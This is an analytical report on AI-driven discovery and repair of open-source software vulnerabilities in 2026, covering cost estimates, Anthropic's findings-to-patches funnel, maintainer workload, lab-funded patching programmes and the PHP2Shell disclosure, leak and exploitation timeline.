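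The total cost also depends on the number of flaws, which depends mostly on how much software the plan covers. If each project has ten real flaws and each fix costs $2,500, hardening the 1,000 most important projects would cost $25 million. Hardening the 10,000 that Omega aimed at would cost $250 million, and hardening the 500,000 that OpenSSF scores for importance every month would cost $12.5 billion. The choice of how many projects to cover therefore changes the total 500-fold, even if the cost per fix stays the same. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because small projects probably have fewer than ten flaws and Linux has many more.

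Security firms' costs provide a check on the figure for 10,000 projects. Trail of Bits covered 19 projects with 25 engineers in the first week of Patch the Planet. At $250 an hour, that is about $13,000 per project, or $130 million for 10,000, excluding model use and the maintainers' time. At OSTIF's average of $117,000 per published audit, 10,000 audits would cost $1.2 billion. A week's work by an engineer with a model is cheaper, but it will miss things that a longer audit would catch.

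Based on these figures, one serious pass over the most important software would probably cost between $100 million and $1 billion. This estimate is below niplav's median, mainly because it covers less code. Some flaws will survive a single pass, as some did in OpenSSL after two audits.

### What the labs could afford

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have given about $10.5 million in cash since January. By the estimate above, that would pay for about half the labor needed to harden 1,000 projects once. They have also offered around $100 in credits for every $1 in cash, but fixing a flaw takes about $4 of labor for every $1 of model use.

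OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to fund much more of this work. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic put its own at $14 billion in February 2026. Both have probably grown a great deal since. On those figures, the two companies' cash gifts of about $8 million come to roughly two cents for every $100 of annual revenue. The $250 million for 10,000 projects would be a one-off cost of about 75 cents per $100, and niplav's $1.9 billion a one-off cost of $5.60. The labs spend heavily on chips and research, so revenue overstates what they have to spare, but $250 million would still be a minor item in either company's budget.

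The supply of skilled people is a tighter limit. At the pace of that first week, covering 10,000 projects would take one engineer about 260 years, or everyone at Trail of Bits two years. Labs could hire engineers away from other security work, but that would leave other systems less well defended. They could also pay to train new engineers, but few would be ready before open-weight models match today's best models.

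## Whether flaws found with the labs' help get fixed

The shortage of skilled people already shows in the labs' results. Anthropic publicly tracks the flaws its models find in open-source code and what happens to them. As of 2 November, the models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, and maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

### From 37,966 findings to 629 patches

The table compares that count with the one for 22 May given in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

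| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Models had found possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms had reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Those firms had confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers had acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

The top row includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model recorded, before any checking. Six outside firms then try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic says this review limits the whole process. Between May and November the firms reviewed about 4,500 findings while the models added about 15,000, so the backlog grew from 21,119 to 31,590.

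The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which measures how often the models are right. The share that deserves a new patch is lower, because the 94.2% includes previously reported bugs and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those in code that attackers can't normally reach.

Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings after this review. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates, but Anthropic says many real bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It also considers how many reports a project already has. Techzine reported in May that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

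Another 3,225 reports, 63% of the total, went to maintainers without an outside check. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, but the practice is older than OSS Scanner. SecurityWeek put the number of unverified reports at more than 1,100 in May. The public figures don't show whether any project received unchecked reports while confirmed flaws in its code were waiting in Anthropic's queue.

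The total number of reports fell between the October and November updates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic stopped counting many reported findings because they turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. Maintainers had probably already spent time on some of the duplicates.

Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports in May and 71% in November. The share fell partly because some of the newest reports were only days old, but overwork may also have contributed.

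Since May, maintainers have patched nearly 100 flaws a month, compared with 97 in the whole period before. New reports have come in at about 640 a month, more than six times as fast. By November maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, up from 6% in May. At the current pace they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, though some of those are probably false or not worth fixing.

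Serious flaws did somewhat better, with maintainers having patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, or 14%, as of May. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that a flaw this serious takes two weeks to fix on average. That average can only include finished repairs, so most of the delay for the other flaws is probably the wait before anyone starts work on them. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for severe flaws takes effect in January, and unless projects speed up, many flaws could become public without a patch.

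Little of the published work so far concerns the software that most websites run on. Anthropic names a project once a flaw's disclosure period ends, and its November list included one high-severity flaw in Nginx, one critical flaw in OpenSSL, two in the Linux kernel and three in FreeBSD. But 37 of the roughly 95 CVE records were for the cryptographic library wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. The balance may change as more disclosure periods end.

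### The load on maintainers

Anthropic's reports add to those that maintainers already get from others. OpenSSL's security inbox gets roughly 70 messages a month. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, has said it took 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a typical security report. At that rate, OpenSSL's team would spend about one to two working weeks a month reading them.

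After Linus Torvalds complained about duplicate reports, the Linux project changed its rules to direct them away from its private security list, as Afroz and colleagues describe. The loss of secrecy probably does little harm, since a flaw that several unrelated people have found with widely available tools is unlikely to stay secret for long.

The complaint at cURL has changed since the project closed its bug bounty in January. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of security reports cURL confirmed was back to around 16% by April, about where it stood before the surge in false reports. By October Stenberg was describing the problem as "high volume, high quality", and his team now has more real flaws to fix. It is hard to say how much of the change came from ending the bounty, which removed a reason to send bad reports, and how much from the models,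 which improved in the same months.

Other organisations have closed reporting channels too. HackerOne suspended some submissions in the spring, and on 1 October Google paused reports of product vulnerabilities to its open-source bounty. Google has far more security staff than any open-source foundation, so its decision suggests that money alone doesn't make a flood of reports manageable. Closing a bounty also stops payments to people who send good reports. Private reporting is still growing elsewhere, and GitHub (2026) wrote on 30 November that its system was in use "at record scale".

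A lab that wanted to help could pay for bounties, but that would mostly buy more reports, which these projects already have in abundance.

### Why cheaper discovery doesn't speed up repairs

The five-part cost model from Pesoli and colleagues also helps to work out what limits the number of fixes. It multiplies N_c, the number of reports, by π_s, the share that turn out to be real, to get N_s, the number of real flaws. Each part of the cost depends on one of these numbers or on the amount of model use.

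| Term | Work | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| C_G | Generating reports | Number of model runs × cost of the text read and written in each, plus computing and tools |
| C_V | Checking that each report is real and new | N_c × hours per report × hourly pay |
| C_I | Showing what an attacker could do with a flaw | N_s × hours per flaw × hourly pay |
| C_R | Preparing a patch and tests | N_s × hours per flaw × hourly pay |
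| C_T | Prioritising, reviewing and releasing the fix | N_s × hours per flaw × hourly pay |

Checking depends on the number of reports, while the later work depends on the number of real flaws. The cost of each accepted fix, leaving out C_I because many fixes don't need it, is:

C_accepted = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N_c × π_s)

In the earlier Firefox example, a fifth of the reports described real flaws. Each report took one hour to check, and each real flaw took four hours to patch and two to review and release. Including the $10,000 search, each fix cost about $2,100. If a lab did the search for free, the cost would fall by only 21%, to about $1,660.

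If searching were free, people would also be tempted to search more. Ten times as many reports, with the same share of them real, would take 2,440 hours of work, well over a year for one full-time person.

Money is only part of the problem, because the maintainers have a fixed number of hours. The same model gives the time that they need for each fix, where h_v, h_r and h_t are the hours for checking, patching and releasing:

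Hours per fix = h_v / π_s + h_r + h_t

For raw reports from the Firefox search, that is 5.1 + 4 + 2, or 11.1 hours. The next table applies the same calculation to a small project whose maintainers can spare 40 hours a month for security. In the last two rows, each patch arrives with a test that demonstrates the flaw, so the maintainers can check both in the two hours of review. The third row assumes they reject a third of the patches and spend another six hours writing and releasing each replacement.

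| What the project receives | Maintainers' hours per fix | Fixes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reports, a fifth of them real | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| Checked reports, 94% of them real | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Checked reports with patches, a third of which fail review | 4 | 10 |
| Checked reports with patches that all pass review | 2 | 20 |

Better or cheaper searching wouldn't change any of these results, because it adds no fixes while a project has a backlog. A second person with 40 hours a month doubles the number of fixes in every row. Searching limits the number of fixes only when a project has run out of reports.

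The assumption that a third of patches fail is realistic. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected or corrected about 34% of the proposed fixes, even in reports they had confirmed as real.

Mozilla shows what a project that employs its own developers and security staff can do. It reported 271 bugs that Mythos had identified for Firefox 150, and in April it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. That is more than four times the monthly number of patches that Anthropic has counted across hundreds of open-source projects since May. Mozilla also connected the model to its existing systems for testing, removing duplicates, tracking bugs and releasing fixes. Pesoli and colleagues credit that whole process with making the results useful, and few volunteer projects could build anything like it.

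### Programmes that send checked flaws and patches

OpenAI's programme Patch the Planet pays security engineers to do much of this work. In the programme's first week, Trail of Bits opened 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and filed 51 public issues across 19 projects. By the end of that week, maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. These numbers leave out most of what the engineers reported privately.

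In many of the merged changes, engineers added tests, automated scans and sometimes features that maintainers had been meaning to write, rather than repairing vulnerabilities. At python.org, they installed a tool that checks the project's automated workflows for security mistakes and fixed everything it flagged. Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions may not have been bug fixes. The 37 merges therefore overstate the number of flaws removed, but some of them should prevent future ones.

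The Python web library aiohttp needed less help. Engineers privately reported a group of problems, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Clear, checked reports were enough for a team that had the time and skill to act on them.

A later, undated tally from Trail of Bits covers 72 codebases. The engineers had reported 2,055 issues and written patches for 679, and maintainers had merged 472 (70%) of those patches. Although the programme was designed to deliver patches, writing them had fallen well behind finding flaws, and 1,376 confirmed issues had no patch yet.

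Microsoft and GitHub tried a smaller version, called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, including the web server Caddy, the web framework Express and the Java networking library Netty.

A Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), gives more detail. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The checking took about two days per project. By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws.

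Checking took two days for each of six projects, which comes to 12 working days if one person did it and 84 if all seven did. That is between a fifth of a day and a day and a half of checking per fix, not counting GitHub's work or the maintainers'. A lab could spare that much staff time, although each fix might take longer if the programme moved on to less responsive projects.

| Programme | Projects | Flaws or issues reported | Fixes | Share fixed |
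|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scans, 2 November | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, later tally | 72 | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |
| MDASH, 15 November | 6 | 99 | 55 | 56% |

The ranking fits the idea that more human preparation produces more fixes, but the programmes don't count the same things. Anthropic says its 629 are flaws for which maintainers have released a fix. Only 14 of the MDASH fixes had reached an official release, so on that stricter measure the pilot's success rate is 14%, barely above Anthropic's. The rate should rise as the projects publish new versions. Patch the Planet's total includes issues that aren't vulnerabilities.

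The projects also differ. Those in Patch the Planet asked to take part, while Anthropic's scans cover many that never asked for help. All six in MDASH already had support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which is getting another $5.5 million in cloud credits and money for training and expertise, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports*. A fairer test would be to send raw reports to half of a group of similar projects and checked patches to the other half, then compare the fixes each half had released after three months.

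Trail of Bits found that models tend to rate every flaw as critical unless the project has written down what it counts as a security problem. Good documentation at pyca, a group of Python cryptography projects, sharply reduced the number of false reports. The Apache Software Foundation wrote a threat model, a description of which attacks the software should resist, for each project before scanning. It reports that scanning then cost about a fifth less and that projects had fewer irrelevant findings to deal with. Paying someone to write these documents with the maintainers would be a cheap way for labs to help, and the work would need doing only once because any later scan could use the documents, whichever company's model ran it.

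### Which reports maintainers act on

Liu and colleagues conducted the largest study of AI in bug reports, examining 120,918 public reports from 101 projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They picked 100 popular projects at random from those with a moderate number of reports and added the Linux kernel. One AI model labelled each report for signs of AI use and for the maintainers' verdict, a second model repeated the labelling, and three people settled the disagreements.

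Reports with some sign of AI use rose from 0.7% of the total in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Most came from people who had run into a problem and used AI to diagnose it or write it up. Reports of bugs that AI had discovered were still rare, but they grew from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

Maintainers largely ignored these AI-discovered bugs. They confirmed about a quarter as real and left 62% without a clear verdict. Fewer than one in five received a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and the same three months, counting maintainers' actions, such as asking a question or testing the bug. Maintainers took 0.93 fewer actions on each AI-discovered report than on an ordinary one, but 0.46 more on reports where AI had helped a person.

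Liu and colleagues suggest that nobody had run into the AI-discovered bugs in practice, and that there was often no person to answer questions about them. That explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it. It also applies to bugs found by labs, which are good at finding ones that no user has noticed.

Confirmation rates also varied with the kind of help AI gave. Among reports with a verdict, the odds that maintainers confirmed a bug were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce it. If maintainers confirmed half of otherwise similar reports, that would raise the share to about 69%. The odds were 1.42 times as high when AI had helped with diagnosis, while help with writing the report made no clear difference. People who reproduce a bug before reporting it may be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

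When AI reproduces a flaw, the result still needs checking. Maintainers rejected 24% of the demonstrations that reporters openly credited to AI (eight of only 34), compared with 5% of the others.

The researchers then followed their own advice and sent projects 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs, after rerunning each demonstration on the latest version and assigning a person to answer questions. Maintainers had confirmed 37 (70%), rejected two and not decided on the rest. The confirmation rate for AI-discovered bugs in the main study was only 26%. Part of the difference probably came from how the bugs were found, because the researchers found all 53 by fuzzing, which produces an input that triggers the bug, while about half of the AI-discovered bugs in the main study came from reading code.

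The study is also limited here because it covers public reports, most of them about ordinary bugs, while people usually report serious vulnerabilities privately. Maintainers may pay more attention to a private security report from a named lab.

Afroz and colleagues measured the load on projects up to December 2025, before this year's surge, Mythos and the labs' programmes. In 2025 the 294 repositories they studied received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, or about 520 extra a week, which is fewer than two per project. The share that maintainers merged fell by only about 1% overall, compared with 18% for one-time contributors. For the average project this was a nuisance rather than the flood the title suggests, though some busy projects fared much worse.

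In their survey of 229 open-source practitioners, only 34% were likely to expand triage by rotating the job or asking the community to help. About 73% were likely to tighten automated tests, and 71% to close submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them. If projects can't find more people to sort reports on their own, someone outside has to pay for them.

### Delays after the fix

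After a project publishes an advisory about a flaw it has fixed, GitHub's staff review it. Only reviewed advisories trigger GitHub's automatic alerts to developers whose software uses the affected package. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected all 35,774 reviewed advisories in September and searched the history of 7,643 repositories for fixes that credited an AI agent.

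They found 469 advisories linked to such traces, 431 of them from 2026. The traces appeared in 6% to 10% of the advisories published each month from July to September. Claude appeared in about two-thirds of those with a direct credit. The researchers discarded another 29 matches because "Devin" referred to two human contributors with that first name, not the AI programming agent. The true share is probably higher, since some projects lose the credit when they combine several changes into one.

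AI is therefore already helping to write fixes for serious flaws, and the Patch the Planet figures show that this work is in short supply. About half of the linked advisories were rated high or critical, a similar share to other advisories from the same months. The traces don't show how much of each fix the AI wrote, or whether it saved the maintainers time.

GitHub fell behind on reviewing advisories, even though it reviewed 1,560 in May, more than five times its usual monthly number. For advisories published first by the projects, the median wait for review rose from 0.4 days among those that entered GitHub's database in January to 41.4 days among those that entered in September. Advisories linked to AI waited about as long as the others, an average of 22 days compared with 19, and the difference could be due to chance.

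Users can still install a fix during this delay, but many get no automatic warning that they need one. A lab that paid for more patches without helping with this review would lengthen the queue. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it can hire reviewers on its own.

### Help that would produce more fixes

Most of the labs' support is in model use, but for projects with a backlog, an extra dollar would be better spent on fixes. Outside firms have confirmed 4,147 findings that Anthropic hasn't reported after review. Fixing them all would cost about $3.7 million, assuming each patch takes four hours to prepare and two for a maintainer to review and release, at $150 an hour. That is about a tenth of the $35 million in credits that Anthropic put into its Defender Advantage Fund. Spending the same amount on searches, at the prices in the Firefox example, would add around 8,200 real flaws to the queue.

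The work would take about 25,000 hours, or 14 years of one person's time, and maintainers would have to do a third of it. Duplicates would reduce that total, but hard cases would add to it. PHP's memory flaw took months, so six hours is a poor estimate for the worst problems in a language runtime or a kernel.

Paying people the maintainers already trust looks like the most reliable help, because it adds hours at every step of fixing a flaw. Valsorda's doubts about triage by strangers support this, and the aiohttp case suggests that a capable team can work quickly from good reports alone. Where nobody suitable is available, outside engineers can still check findings and write patches, preferably staying long enough to answer questions and revise patches that maintainers reject.

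AI tools may eventually reduce the hours that each fix takes. Maintainers of Apache Airflow use the AI tools in Apache Magpie to investigate security reports and prepare fixes, but the project hasn't published a measurement of the time saved. Usage credits spent this way would reduce the backlog if maintainers spend less time checking the agent's work than doing it themselves.

Scanning is still useful for projects that keep up with their reports. Before offering help, a lab could ask a project how many confirmed flaws are waiting and how many its team fixed last month. A project with 60 waiting and four fixed has a 15-month backlog at that rate, and needs people to fix flaws more than it needs a scan.

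## Whether fixes reach servers before attackers do

After a project releases a fix, the people who run its software still have to install it, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. The largest test so far came in October 2026, when PHP's developers repaired two flaws that an OpenAI-funded audit had helped expose. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and the pair soon became known as PHP2Shell. Most of the dates below come from the PHP Foundation up to the leak and from security companies after it.

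| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins auditing PHP |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying flaw |
| 24 August | The security firm Wiz reports further ways to attack PHP |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 17 October | Someone tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October | The flaws' CVE numbers leak, two days before the planned release |
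| 21 October | PHP's developers release the fixes a day early |
| 23 October | Attackers begin a campaign that breaks into firewalls containing PHP |
| 24 October | A decoy server records a confirmed takeover |
| 26 October | The security firm Dream reports 25 breached machines |
| 23 November | News breaks of another PHP flaw with similar effects |

### Ten weeks to a fix

Wiz, which belongs to Google, found the problem by accident. In early August, Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik asked an AI agent whether a weakness in WordPress also affected Drupal. Eight hours later the agent reported that Drupal was not affected, but that it had noticed a problem in PHP itself. Tzadik at first assumed the model was wrong, according to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, a summary of a report in TIME. Wiz's staff spent several days reproducing the problem and finding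 its cause.

About 15 people then worked on the repair and talked almost daily, with no contracts between the competing companies. They finished 71 days after Calif's report. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the repair needed major changes to PHP's engine. The researchers also kept finding new ways to use the flaws, so a fix rushed out in early September might soon have needed another.

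The PHP fix came 71 days after the report, within the traditional 90-day limit. Under the 30-day limit that Anthropic is introducing for severe flaws, one reported on 11 August would become public on 10 September, almost six weeks before that fix. PHP is a good example of why the new limit needs its exception for difficult cases.

A long embargo is also risky, because more organisations learn of the flaw as they prepare for the fix. If each of n organisations has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 14% for 15 organisations and 63% for 100.

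### The leak

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* traces the leak to a pseudonymous user of the forum Hacker News. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after the firm deleted it. PHP's developers warned everyone to get ready but couldn't release the fix immediately because they were still packaging it.

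Early the next morning Chainguard published software images that contained the fix. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance so that its users could update as soon as the flaws became public. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding "weeks of work by many parties", since attackers could now examine the fix while nearly everyone else waited for it. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), an article in The Record, reports the accusation and says Chainguard did not answer the publication's questions. Another press account describes the release as an accident.

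Two of the known lapses came from companies that were helping with the repair, and OpenAI's programme was paying one of them. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) called the cooperation a model in some ways, but said it broke down "at the moment of truth". A lab that funds an audit could at least ask its contractors not to prepare publicity until the fix is out.

Governments and companies responded by taking systems offline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who couldn't patch to do the same, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP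 vulnerabilities*, reports that Nintendo did so too. These shutdowns therefore caused much of the visible disruption in those days, though they may have prevented some break-ins.

### Which attacks succeeded

News reports in the following week seemed to contradict each other, partly because they counted different things. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, an internet company, said it saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and later millions. But many such requests weren't attacks. The Czech hosting company Webglobe received thousands, and its technology chief said in *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, a sponsored article on Lupa.cz, that most came from tools that let operators check whether their own servers were vulnerable.

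The earliest known attempt was on 17 October, four days before the release, when someone using an anonymous connection tried the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers, which record what attackers do. Amazon doesn't know how that person learned of the flaws. It saw more attempts from about 02:00 on 21 October but couldn't tell whether they would have worked on a real system.

The PHP Foundation examined several attack programs that circulated on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked. Its director later said that nobody had reported a successful attack before the fix. Both statements are compatible with Amazon's, because a failed attempt on a decoy isn't a successful attack. On 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials also said that no attack had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

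Two security companies reported successful attacks and later retracted their claims. Sophos withdrew its report on 22 October after finding only scans and failed attempts (ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*). Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, linked a breach at a European government agency to PHP on 23 October and retracted the link two days later. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* covers that retraction and a better-documented case, in which Adel Karimi, of the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful takeovers of a decoy server and could match each one to the request that caused it. He had configured the server to make the attack easier.

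The first known victims were 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and one internal server. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that, according to Dream, the Chinese group behind the break-ins began probing organisations in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea on 23 October. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that Unit 42 independently verified the attackers' tools and results. To gain full control, the group combined the PHP flaw with a Linux flaw that had been public since May.

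The record suggests that attempts began on 17 October, that no known attempt succeeded before the fix, and that confirmed successes started two or three days after it. By mid-November there had been only a handful of these, though more may still come to light. In early November, Wiz had not yet seen a complete attack in its own data.

The number probably stayed low because the attack is hard to carry out, rather than because operators patched quickly. Most vulnerable servers were still unpatched two weeks later. Code that works against one server usually fails against the next, so someone has to adapt it each time. This difficulty may not protect unpatched servers for long. Hacktron found that the leading AI models could adapt the code in hours, though the open models it tested couldn't do it at all. Trail of Bits says it has built a version that works on standard configurations, and it hasn't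 released the code.

### The case for the audit

OpenAI presented the episode as a success, saying, "To our knowledge, frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Black October*). The first attempt Amazon recorded came more than two months after Calif's report, which fits the claim.

There is also good evidence that others were close to finding the flaw. Wiz's agent found it while looking for something else, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted three independent teams that reached the same conclusion within about five weeks. A month earlier, researchers had used an OpenAI model to find a similarly serious flaw in WordPress itself, which took about ten hours and $25 of computing (Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell*, 2026). Attackers were soon using that flaw to install back doors on websites (Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of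 wp2shell*, 2026). If a flaw in widely used software costs so little to find, people with bad intentions will probably look too.

But all three PHP teams had relied on advanced AI, and at least two used OpenAI's. Wiz wrote that proving the danger took steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", according to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026). Attackers with weaker models might have needed many more months, but they would still have succeeded eventually if open models kept improving at their recent pace.

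### The case against it

The opposite view is that the flaw had done no harm for over a decade before the audit turned it into an emergency. Tom's Hardware makes a version of this argument, noting that the flaws might never have been exploitable without AI. PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't found a way to attack it.

The emergency was expensive. If 46 million servers needed the update, roughly the number in one survey, and each took an average of two minutes of somebody's time, the work took about 1.5 million hours. At $50 an hour, that is $77 million, nearly a hundred times what the PHP Foundation spent in 2025. The two-minute average is a guess, since a large company can update a thousand servers at once while a small business may have to pay someone for an afternoon.

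However, this burden came mostly from the flaw and only partly from the audit. Without OpenAI's funding, Wiz would still have reported the problem on 24 August, so the programme brought PHP's emergency repair forward by only 13 days. The programme mattered more in the ten weeks that followed, when OpenAI and its partners supplied researchers and helped security companies prepare, and on 20 October, when one of those partners posted its video.

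The 17 October attempt could count for or against the audit, depending on how the attacker learned of the flaws. If the attacker found them independently, the audit gave PHP a fix within four days of the first known attempt, when it might otherwise have had none for months. If the attacker learned of them from someone inside the embargo, the process meant to protect servers gave the attacker the means to attack them. Nobody has published evidence for either explanation.

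The problem could have been fixed more cheaply two years earlier, but the few people who knew PHP's engine well were too busy to settle on a repair. Hiring two more such experts at the PHP Foundation's average pay would have cost about $140,000 a year. The team might still have disagreed over which fix to choose, but it would have had time to test the options without a deadline.

### Old versions and temporary filters

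PHP's developers published fixes only for version 8.2 and later. Estimates of how many servers this leaves without a fix vary. The security group at Cisco, a network company, thought that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that nearly 73% of installations were running versions past the end of their support. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Only 85,000 of them, fewer than 2%, had the newest releases available before the emergency.

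A version past its end of support may still be protected, because other people sometimes repair it. At Webglobe, engineers updated the supported versions on 1,200 servers in about three hours. That evening they installed fixes for versions back to 5.6, prepared by a volunteer packager named Ondřej Surý. They had to write their own fixes for anything older, which took all of the next day. The company behind LiteSpeed, a commercial web server, had no fixes ready for three of the older versions, so Webglobe switched to Surý's packages, whose download servers were overloaded.

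A lot of the older web therefore depended on one person's unofficial work, on a day when OpenAI was running a coalition with many of the largest names in security. Paying two engineers to produce such fixes full-time would cost about $540,000 a year at $150 an hour, or 1.5% of what Anthropic put into its Defender Advantage Fund. However, reliable fixes for old versions make it easier to keep using them. A funder could limit this by announcing an end date for each version well in advance.

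Filters can protect a server that nobody has patched yet. Cloudflare's filters sit between visitors and its customers' websites and block requests that look like the attack. Cloudflare switched them on at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, about 11 hours before the scheduled release. Webglobe managed to put temporary protection on only some of its servers, and PHP's developers said that only the update would remove the danger. Filters also have to be ready before a flaw becomes public, so their makers must be told about it early, which adds to the risk of a leak. Telling a company the size of Cloudflare is probably worth that risk, because its filter covers millions of sites.

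Two weeks after the release, about 29 million of 46 million servers (63%) were still vulnerable to PHP2Shell, according to figures from the internet scanner Censys in @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). The true share may be lower, because an unofficial fix often leaves the version number unchanged. ITPro quotes Christiaan Beek, a security researcher at Rapid7, as saying that outside scans gave misleading answers "in both directions".

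Few of those servers have an owner a lab could usefully contact, but hosting companies each manage thousands of them. A lab could get fixes installed faster by helping a few hundred of these companies than by alerting individual site owners. So far OpenAI has released a tool that lets operators check whether their PHP version is affected (IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站：PHP 高危漏洞被修复*), which helps people who already know they run PHP.

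### How long operators have

The time between a patch and the first attack has shrunk. Companies used to give themselves seven to ten days to test and roll out an update. In June, Bayer's security chief said that technology suppliers now put the gap at six hours and 40 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*. Federal News Network's *Federal vulnerability management is stuck. A patch wave is coming anyway* (2026) cites a tracker in which the average time from disclosure to a confirmed attack is under a day.

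These figures include only flaws that somebody attacked, and attackers ignore nearly all flaws. But the attacks that do happen come quickly, and operators can't tell in advance which flaws will be attacked. In August, for example, an attacker began work four days after a security notice about PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, and broke into the first real victim less than four hours later. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that the security firm GreyNoise eventually identified 395 affected organisations in 48 countries. The attacker gained control of the whole network at only 12 of them.

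AI speeds up the step of comparing old and new code. In November, on a server that attackers had left exposed, Google's researchers found AI agents configured to make this comparison and then build an attack. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes are losing their value because agents can turn small public clues into working exploits. PHP's experience supports part of this argument, since a pair of CVE numbers was enough to start a rush, but none of the hurriedly written programs that the Foundation examined that evening worked.

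Demanding faster patching has limited effect. India's computer emergency team now expects organisations to fix flaws under active attack within 12 hours on internet-facing systems. Andrey Lukashenkov, of the vulnerability-data company Vulners, called such rules "a logistical nightmare" for global companies, where approvals have to cross time zones. According to the Federal News Network commentary, officials who approve updates in US agencies are often slow because a bad update could end their careers.

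Their fear has some basis. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase and others within a week. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, took them as a sign that hurried patching was breaking things, but the evidence for that is thin. The US director of national intelligence blamed patching for one outage, at the National Security Agency, but according to the Associated Press, the government and the companies saw no evidence that the failures were connected.

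### More alarms in November

The same week, a serious flaw came to light in Java, a programming language that about 90% of the largest American companies use. Hendrix and Faler count it as part of the surge in discoveries that AI has caused since April, though it's unclear whether a lab's programme played any part. They also report that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Bank of America, they add, had hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos found, which no open-source foundation could do.

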